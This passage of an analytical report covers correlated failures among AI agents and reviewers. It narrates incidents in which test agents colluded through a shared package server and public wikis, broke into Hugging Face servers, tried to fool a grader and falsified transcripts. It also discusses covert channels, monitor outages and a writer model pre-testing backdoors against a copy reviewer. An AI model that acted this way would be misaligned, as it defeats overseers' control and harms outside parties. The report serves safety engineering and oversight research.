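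The agents worked out within hours how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended method. Most of their joint work went into trying to fool this grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack gained them nothing.

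To attack Hugging Face, the agents used flaws in its software and login details they had found on the public internet. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. An agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it never sees the grader run. Several agents therefore left behind programs that would post information about the grader to the board after their runs ended, at the risk of spoiling their own results. Others agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail. A developer who scores agents separately to discourage cooperation can't assume that each will protect its own score. But the sacrifice was often smaller than it looks, because many of the volunteers reasoned that they had already ruined their chances.

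Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. One agent stopped because its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Drexler's argument relies on a single defector being able to expose a plan, but a defector can do this only if people are paying attention. A security tool alerted OpenAI to the activity on July 19, six days after the main attack had ended.

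### Why isolating each sandbox did not isolate the set

The sandboxes had no direct connections to one another, but a server connects two agents if one can change something on it and the other can see the change. With n agents on the server, there are n × (n − 1) such paths from one agent to another, or about 1.4 million for 1,200 agents. An engineer who inspected a single sandbox would have seen only its one approved connection.

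Making the server "read-only" for agents is difficult because a cache keeps what its users ask for, so even a request to fetch a package can change its contents. Wijk and colleagues explain that the server did not separate its users' activity, and that agents noticed one another's downloads before any of them started to communicate deliberately. Unlike fixed weights, the server could therefore carry information from one agent to another.

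Removing the shared credential therefore closed only one way of writing to the server. The agents could still create folders with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and the folder names carried messages as effectively as files had.

Having different weights did not keep the agents apart either. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, mixing models reduced collusion because different models guessed different page titles. Mixing models does not offer that protection when agents can list everything on a server, because they don't need to guess titles.

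A server can also connect agents that never run at the same time. In a separate test on July 19, agents running a third model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's cache. These had remained there after the earlier agents' runs ended, and the new agents used them to regain administrator rights.

### What caused the incident

The agents could communicate through the package server, and they also used it to reach the internet. This doesn't explain why so many of them looked for help, or why they treated a stranger's note as an invitation to work together.

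Impossible tasks account for much of the searching. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). Some of this difference may come from how long agents worked, because agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find the board, and an agent with an unsolvable task has a reason to keep going.

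OpenAI attributes the communication partly to training. The company gives some agents an official tool for working together, and agents that use it well do better on their tasks. OpenAI thinks these agents learned to work together and kept doing so in settings without the tool. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but that the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply because training had reinforced it.

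The research model had also been in training while the first message board existed. Erasing the board in July could not remove a habit that training had already put into the weights, which may be why new boards appeared so quickly. Agents started two, about five hours apart. The second became the main one, and its founder did not know about the other.

The evidence about training is weaker than the evidence about the server. It comes from OpenAI's review of its own records, and the outside investigators did not study how the behaviour arose. Comparing the research model with one trained without the collaboration tool would be a better test.

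| Cause | What it explains | What would remain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared package server | How messages passed, and how agents reached the internet | Agents looking for help, which might find another route |
| Impossible tasks | Why agents searched outside their assignments | An open channel that fewer agents would look for |
| Habit of unauthorised communication | Why agents answered notes and wrote their own | An open channel that agents might still learn to use |

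### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has removed the package server from its research sandboxes. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, which separate it from the host more strictly than the containers OpenAI used before. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and across the surrounding cluster. OpenAI also says that high-risk workloads can no longer reach the internet indirectly, through a service that has access.

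OpenAI is also training agents to report a broken task or stop working on it, and to distrust instructions from sources without authority over them. It requires monitors to read agents' reasoning and actions during all training with tools and all tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors raise a severe alert, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

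None of these monitors covered the tests in July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic for other kinds of incident, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this one.

More broadly, OpenAI's technical report advises giving each security goal "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack. This applies separation of privilege to a whole research system. But someone still has to check whether the controls are independent. If both layers of network control took their approved destinations from the same list, both would allow connections to a dangerous service on that list. The package server was dangerous because the sandboxes had permission to use it.

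Several of the new defences also rely on OpenAI's own models. A model similar to the agent is useful for testing security, since it is likely to find the holes the agent would find, but it is a risk as a monitor because it might accept the same actions the agent does.

### An investigation that relied on a model under investigation

The outside investigators also faced this second problem. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and far too little time to read them, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided. But copies of Sol were among the agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

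Wijk and colleagues report that Sol overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early figure. In a search for transcripts that agents had falsified, it found 96 but missed others, including that of the agent that founded the main board. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the matter, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious.

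A check by a copy can fail in this way. The second opinion was as lenient as the first, and if the investigators had not read the evidence themselves, they might have taken the agreement as confirmation. They found no sign that either agent had understated the deception on purpose. They also saw no case of Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed one, and they note that reading about collusion might have made Sol more inclined to collude.

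Some findings depend on Sol more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents is close to the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found with a simple text search for references to the board. The messages come from a copy of the server's contents, so their existence does not depend on Sol's judgement. Claims about why agents joined the attack, or how well they worked together, depend much more on what Sol selected and how it summarised the material. The investigators suspect that Sol described the agents' motives too charitably and exaggerated their coordination.

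Another company's model could have repeated part of the analysis, which would have shown how far the conclusions depended on Sol. Both models would still have used data that OpenAI supplied, from dates it chose. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. OpenAI's own report drew partly on the investigators' work, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if the inquiries had been separate.

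### Agents that met on public websites

In September 2026, four independent researchers reported that agents had been trading answers to a timed test on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents started posting there on May 24, and a moderator cleaned up the wiki on June 2. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. They noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with titles beginning with ZZZ.

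These agents were allowed to read the web but not to post on it. Some old wiki software accepts edits through the kind of request that normally only fetches a page, so a filter that let agents fetch pages also let them edit these wikis. As with the package server, the rule could work only if reading changed nothing on the server.

OpenAI has accepted responsibility for part of this activity. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported on September 5 that the company said its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. Five days later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. By then volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these had only a few posts, and the volunteers had not linked most of them to any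 company. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think the agents responsible were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

The number of agents is uncertain too. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 names on the German wiki's messages, but the agents chose these names themselves, and one agent could have used several.

It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that OpenAI may have been training the agents at the time, and that training could have taught later agents where earlier ones had met. If so, later agents got the wiki's address from their weights, which was possible only because training was still changing those weights.

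Agents from another company have also found one another online. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI identified.

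AISI had deliberately given all the agents internet access, so none of them broke out of its sandbox. A set-up mistake also led agents in some runs to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. However, agents acted similarly in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so fixing impossible tasks would probably reduce such behaviour but not end it.

### Leaks, faults and outages in shared serving systems

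Components can share infrastructure even if they have no tools. Companies that serve AI models usually run many customers' requests on the same machines, so a writer and a reviewer may share them too. Those machines can leak information from one to the other, make both perform badly, or stop both at once.

| Problem | What happens | Would perfect isolation prevent it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
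| Leak | One component learns something about another's work | Yes | Separate caches, and memory that the system clears between users |
| Common fault | Several components give worse answers during the same period | No | Different serving systems, and quality checks during use |
| Common outage | Several components stop at once | No | A backup elsewhere, and a rule to halt when a check is missing |

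Prompt caches can leak information through response times. A server that has recently processed the beginning of a prompt can reuse the results, so it answers sooner when the same text arrives again. If customers share a cache, a quick answer can reveal that someone else recently sent that text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested commercial services for these timing differences in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They detected caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI, and several providers changed their systems after learning of the problem.

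Two agents could in principle use such a cache to communicate. One would send a certain passage to mean "yes" and hold it back to mean "no", and the other would send the same passage and time the response to see whether the passage was cached. Both would need access to submit prompts and would have to settle on the passage without discussing it. The channel would be slow and unreliable. The audit showed a risk to customers' privacy but did not test whether agents would use the cache this way.

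Shared processor memory can leak far more. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf of Trail of Bits, a security company, showed that some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs. A program on the same processor could read what a language model had left there. On one AMD processor, the researchers recovered enough to reconstruct a model's answers to another user. The attacker must be able to run a program on the same processor, which many services do not allow. Manufacturers have since fixed some of the affected devices.

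Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made several models worse without passing information between components. In August and September 2025, one bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a different purpose. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A second bug made models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and affected two versions of Claude Opus as well as Sonnet. A third interfered with how models chose their next word. If a developer had used Opus to write code and Sonnet to review it, the same bug could have affected both models despite their different weights.

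Such faults can make a safety test misleading, because they come and go. Suppose that a shared server works properly 98% of the time, when a writer and a reviewer each fail on 1% of cases, independently of each other. During the other 2% of the time, each fails on half of its cases. Each component's average failure rate is then 1.98%, and independence would predict joint failure on 0.04% of cases. The actual rate is

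0.98 × 0.01² + 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.51%,

which gives a coincident-failure ratio of about 13. A developer who tested the pair only while the server was working properly would measure a ratio of 1.

When OpenAI's package server failed on July 4, every sandbox that relied on it was cut off at once. The failure was also a warning of something worse. Shared outages matter most when they affect the components that monitor the agents. Suppose a company runs two monitors, each offline 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are offline 0.01% of the time. If half of each monitor's outages come from a server they share, both are offline about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. This does little harm if the agents must stop when both monitors are offline, but if they can keep running, they do so unmonitored for nearly two days a year.

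### Whether better isolation would be enough

A defender of isolation can reply that these incidents show a need for better sandboxes but don't count against isolation, because the agents were never isolated. OpenAI connected its sandboxes to a server that did not keep users apart, and AISI connected its own to the internet. Providers can give each customer a separate prompt cache, and processors can clear their memory.

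The reply is largely right about leaks. Every leak described here passed through a shared system that one party could alter and another could observe, and engineers can remove many such systems. OpenAI could have given each run its own copy of the approved packages, frozen before the run and deleted afterwards. Frozen copies, like fixed weights, cannot carry messages between agents, though a malicious package included in every copy could still harm all of them.

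But developers cannot always tell whether a sandbox is good enough. OpenAI had tested and validated the one that failed, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The software that enforces a boundary can also have flaws. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* says "Containers don't contain", because containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel has vulnerabilities.

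The number of agents makes this worse. Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way through a boundary. If the agents search independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which is 1% for 100 agents and 86% for 20,000. Copies tend to try the same things, so 20,000 copies are less thorough than this suggests. On the other hand, once an agent has found a way through, it can tell the others if they share a message board. A sandbox that has held in tests with a few agents may therefore fail when a company runs thousands.

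Some tasks also require shared infrastructure. Agents that write software together need a common code repository, and a research agent needs the web. A developer can limit and record what passes through these connections and watch for misuse, but cannot claim that the agents are isolated.

Where a developer does make that claim, it should cover all the agents and everything they can reach, including caches and logs. The developer could test it, for example, by running an agent's sandbox twice, once while other agents are busy and once while they are idle, and comparing everything the agent could observe, including how long its requests take. A consistent difference would reveal a connection the designers had missed, but finding none would not prove that the agents are isolated.

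## How much reliability can be claimed without assuming independence

The experiments on copies and on models from different makers give little reason to believe that two reviewers' misses are independent, so multiplying their miss rates can make a pair look much more reliable than it is. Without assuming independence, a developer must either claim much less reliability or find out how often both reviewers miss the same problem.

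### Bounds that need no assumption

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 5% of flaws. The share that gets past both could be anything from zero, if their misses never coincide, to 5%, if they always do. From the miss rates alone, we can claim only that the pair misses at most 5%, which is already true of either reviewer alone. The second reviewer may catch many of the flaws the first misses, but we can't claim this without evidence about how much their misses overlap. Adding eight more reviewers with the same miss rate wouldn't lower the 5% bound, because all ten could miss the same flaws.

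The position is different for a chain of components that must all work, such as agents that each handle one step of a payment. If there are m components and pᵢ is the probability that component i works, then

probability that all work ≥ max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)).

The system is least reliable when no two components ever fail on the same job, because each failure then spoils a different job. If four components each work 99% of the time, their failures can spoil at most 4% of jobs, so the system works at least 96% of the time. Independence would give 96.06%, so dropping the assumption barely lowers the reliability that can be claimed. If the four components each work 75% of the time, their failures could spoil every job, so the guaranteed minimum is zero, while independence would give 32%. As *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out, the minimum is zero whenever the average reliability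 of m components is 1 − 1/m or less.

When every component in a chain must work, shared weaknesses raise the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Four copies that each work 75% of the time and always fail together complete 75% of jobs, while four independent copies would complete 32%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain of similar components, but overestimates the reliability of similar reviewers that are supposed to back each other up.

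### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design safety equipment for nuclear and industrial plants have the same problem with redundant valves and sensors. Many of them use the beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems. The model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group at once, and that the rest strike each component independently. If two components each fail at rate q, then approximately

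joint failure rate = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If two reviewers each miss 5% of flaws and β is 0.1, about 0.70% of flaws get past both, 0.5% through common causes and 0.2% by coincidence.

| β | Both reviewers miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.48% | 1.9 times |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 2.8 times |
| 0.2 | 1.16% | 4.6 times |
| 0.4 | 2.09% | 8.4 times |
| 1 (identical misses) | 5% | 20 times |

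Common causes soon limit what redundancy can achieve. With β at 0.1, a third reviewer lowers the failure rate from 0.70% to 0.51%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 0.5%. Under this model, a group's failure rate can be at most 1/β times lower than a single component's, which is ten times in this case.

#### Where engineers get β

Typical values of β for well-designed redundant equipment are between 1% and 10%, with higher values for components that share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Many of these figures began as expert judgement. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) checked them against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. The industry's handbook gave values of 5–7% for the main kinds of equipment, but estimates from the records were 11–20%. For fire dampers, the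 value rose from 5% to 20%. When failures are rare, the joint failure rate is almost proportional to β, so a calculation using the handbook's figure for fire dampers would have understated joint failures about fourfold. For certain kinds of equipment, some sites had recorded no common-cause failures while others had recorded a great many.

Some shared failures should not be counted in β. During a fire at one site, several shutdown valves closed too slowly. They all drew power from the same hydraulic unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Hauge and colleagues say engineers should ideally model such a unit as a separate source of failure. An AI developer could do the same with a shared server, whose outages are easy to record, and use β only for causes that are harder to see, such as tendencies learned in training.

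The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more detailed model, which distinguishes failures of two components from failures of the whole group and has parameters estimated from recorded events. But the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) still describes the beta-factor model as useful when data on common causes are scarce. It also warns that components from different manufacturers may have the same design. Even components with different designs can share a type of part. In 1998, packing failures caused failures in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah plant.

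#### Why AI components have no settled value

Engineers can estimate β for a new system by scoring how much its components share. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) does this for digital control systems in nuclear plants. It groups components by what they share and gives each group its own β. A similar scheme for AI could have one value for shared weights, another for a shared prompt and another for a shared server. But someone would have to set these values, and no field data on AI failures is comparable to the maintenance records of valves. An AI company may also replace a model within months, which leaves less time to collect failures than the years a plant can spend recording them for one valve design.

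Existing measurements suggest that β could be much higher for AI models than for hardware. In Kohli's experiment, the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39. If two reviewers that each miss 5% of flaws had the same correlation, they would both miss the same 2.1% of flaws, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4. This estimate is rough because Kohli's models were wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, and rare misses may overlap more or less than common ones. Correlations in other experiments ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, depending on the models and the task.

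*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes faults in hardware and software from cases where a system works as built but does not perform well enough for the situation. On a slippery road, for example, a car may fail both to steer round an obstacle and to brake in time, although nothing in it is broken. According to the framework, technical separation can often deal with shared faults, but designers can only reduce the common factors behind poor performance. Two models that misread the same difficult program are more like a case of poor performance than a shared fault.

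### Finding the worst case that fits the data

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, which reported the 90% overlap between copies, also proposes a way to certify a system without choosing a β. Testers run the components on the same tasks and record which components succeed on each task. With four components, each task produces one of 16 patterns of success and failure. The testers may not know the probability of every pattern, but they can measure how often each component succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together, and so on. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the set of 16 probabilities that fits these measurements and makes the whole system succeed least often.

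A smaller example shows why the measurements help. Suppose that three components each work 60% of the time and that each pair works together 46.5% of the time. The first component works on 60% of tasks. The second works on 46.5% of all tasks alongside it, and so does the third. Those two sets of tasks have to fit inside the 60%, so they must overlap on at least

46.5% + 46.5% − 60% = 33%

of tasks, and all three components work on those. Without the measurements of pairs, the floor would be zero.

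Any finite test gives uncertain measurements, so the method lets each one vary within a confidence interval. The intervals are wide enough that, at least 95% of the time, all of them contain the true values. When they do, the system's real behaviour is among the possibilities searched, so it cannot be worse than the worst of them.

The researchers applied this to four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions. Using the ten success rates of the single copies and pairs, they could certify only that all four copies succeed with a probability of at least 0.2455. Adding the rates for the four groups of three raised this lower bound to 0.4116, with no new missions. All four copies actually succeeded on 53% of the missions. Most of the remaining gap comes from the sample size, since exact measurements of the same 14 rates would have given a lower bound of about 0.527.

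In this case the testers could have counted the missions on which all four copies succeeded, which would support a claim of about 50%. The certificate is more useful when testers have run parts of the system together but nobody has run the whole system. It becomes impractical for large systems, because the number of patterns doubles with each added component.

Similar reasoning limits what a developer can claim about reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each miss 5% of flaws, and 1% of flaws get past both reviewers in any pair. All three might be missing the same 1%, so the developer can't claim that three reviewers miss fewer flaws than two until someone tests all three together.

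### Why a fitted model can get worse with more data

Fitting a model of how the failures depend on one another usually gives a higher figure than the worst case, but measuring only single components and pairs is not enough to check that figure. A common model, the one-factor Gaussian copula, assumes that a single hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the task, links all the failures. For the three components that each work 60% of the time, it implies that all three succeed on the same task 39.2% of the time. But the true figure could be 33.0%, with exactly the same success rates for every component and every pair.

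The researchers simulated data from the 33.0% case, fitted the copula and calculated a lower bound that was meant to be correct 95% of the time. It was correct 36% of the time with 250 simulated missions and 1% with 2,000. With more data, the estimate settled closer to 39.2%, so the bound rose above the true value of 33.0% and stayed there. When the simulated data came from the copula itself, the bound was correct 94–96% of the time. The certificate's floor was correct in all 1,600 simulations.

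The simulations show that a developer might have no way of noticing that a fitted model is misleading. They do not show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the least favourable case that fits the measurements.

The same criticism applies to the beta-factor model, which assumes a particular pattern of failure. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models of a system with 30 components in which every pair has a β of 50%. The average number of components that fail in the first failure event is about two in one model and 15 in another. A β measured on pairs of agents is therefore a poor guide to how many of a large group will fail at once.

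### How many tests a claim needs

Two reviewers need neither a certificate nor a fitted model, because testers can run both on flawed cases and count how often both miss. If the true joint miss rate is r, the probability of seeing no joint miss in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that r is below 0.25%, testers need enough cases that a pair with a rate of exactly 0.25% would get through them all only 5% of the time:

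n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9975) ≈ 1,200.

The pair must therefore handle about 1,200 flawed cases without a joint miss, or about 1,900 if the plan allows for one. A pair has a good chance of passing only if its true joint-miss rate is much lower than the claimed rate. With a true rate of 0.1%, it would get through 1,200 cases without a joint miss only 30% of the time.

Assuming that two reviewers fail independently seems to greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. A reviewer that catches the flaw in each of 59 flawed cases supports a claimed miss rate of at most 5%, and multiplying two such rates gives a 0.25% chance that both miss a flaw. The reduction in testing comes entirely from the assumption, because 59 cases provide almost no evidence about how often both reviewers miss the same flaw.

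Each of these cases must contain a known flaw. If one software change in 20 is flawed, testers would need about 24,000 ordinary changes to obtain 1,200 flawed ones. Planting flaws is quicker, but a reviewer may miss more of a particular writer's flaws than of planted ones. Ghanem also recommends separate figures for each kind of fault, since a reviewer can be independent of a writer on memory errors but closely correlated with it on access rules. Supporting the 0.25% claim for each of ten kinds of fault would take 12,000 flawed cases. Three reviewers that each miss 5% of flaws would jointly miss 0.0125% if they were independent, and confirming that figure would take about 24,000 flawed cases.

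The test cases must also resemble those in real use and differ enough from each other to count as separate tests. A thousand versions of one bug may test the reviewers little more than a single version would. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* limits its certificates to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of components used in testing, so replacing a model means repeating the tests.

Testers must also decide in advance when to stop, unless their test allows for repeated checking. Otherwise, if they keep checking the results and stop as soon as they look good, they will approve bad systems more than 5% of the time. The same paper describes a test based on betting that lets them check after every task. The testers start with a notional stake of 1 and, on each task, bet part of it that the system will succeed, at odds that would be fair if the system were exactly as reliable as the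 claimed minimum. They certify the system if the stake reaches 20. If the system's chance of success never exceeds the minimum, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however long they continue. In simulations of systems exactly at the minimum, no more than 4.7% were wrongly certified at any of the six bet sizes tried.

### When someone can choose the cases

These figures are averages over a set of cases, but an attacker can choose which cases to submit. Ghanem observes that attackers look for the exact mistakes a security system makes and exploit them repeatedly. Suppose that a pair of reviewers misses one flaw in 400. An attacker who submits flawed changes at random will get one past both after about 400 attempts on average, and can then keep using the same kind of flaw. The joint miss rate for that attacker's changes is then close to 100%, although the reviewers haven't changed.

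This problem remains even without assuming independence. The claim that two reviewers jointly miss at most 5% of flaws is also about an average, and it fails if the attacker uses only flaws that both miss. The certificate fails too, because the attacker has replaced the mix of tasks it was based on.

An average can still be informative if an attacker has few attempts and little knowledge. If the first rejected change ends the attacker's access, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 400 chance of success. But a misaligned writing model might not have to guess. If the reviewer is a copy, the writer could draft several backdoors, review each one itself, and submit one it would approve. Its judgement would predict the reviewer's decision less reliably if the reviewer had different tools or came from another company, but correlated errors would still make it better than a guess.

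Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases secret and changing them regularly, because anyone who knows them can prepare a system to pass. This keeps such preparation from skewing the measured rate, but an attacker can still look for flaws that the tests did not include. A developer could also have skilled people search for shared blind spots and report how much effort they needed to find one. That figure would be closer to the real risk than an average, although a failed search would not show that no shared blind spots exist.

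#### Claims that hold for every case

A claim survives this objection if it holds for every input rather than on average. If its assumptions hold, a formal proof that a program never writes outside its own memory means that no input from an attacker can make it do so. CaMeL's guarantees are similar because they hold even if an attacker controls everything the reading model produces. A closed channel also blocks anything the components try to send through it.

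Developers can sometimes make a useful claim without a complete proof. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, considered a complex component paired with one so simple that it might have no faults at all. Suppose that a model reviewer misses 5% of flaws of some kind, and that engineers have analysed a small conventional checker and believe there is a 2% chance that it can ever miss one. If the checker is perfect, nothing gets past the pair. If it isn't, the worst possibility is that it misses everything the reviewer misses. The joint miss rate is therefore at most

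0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%.

This calculation does not assume that the two components fail independently from case to case, but it relies on the 2%, which is a judgement about one program rather than a rate that testers can measure. In *Modeling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended this work to a second component that is only "quasi-perfect".

This claim becomes 20 times weaker if an attacker can choose the flaw. The attacker can pick one that the model reviewer always misses, which raises the 5% to 100%, but the attack still succeeds only if the checker is imperfect. The chance of that is 2%, no matter how many attempts the attacker makes or how well they know the model.

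Ghanem makes a related argument for keeping the power to stop a system outside the models it contains. An attacker who compromises a model also compromises every check that runs on it, which leaves only controls that do not depend on the model, such as a simple automatic monitor with limits set by a person. Such a control can limit the damage even when every reviewer has the same blind spot, though it does not prevent the first failure.

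These claims cover only what someone has stated exactly, so they do not cover flaws such as a rule missing from the specification. A developer must still rely on models and people to find those flaws, and has no miss rate that would hold against an attacker who knows what they overlook.
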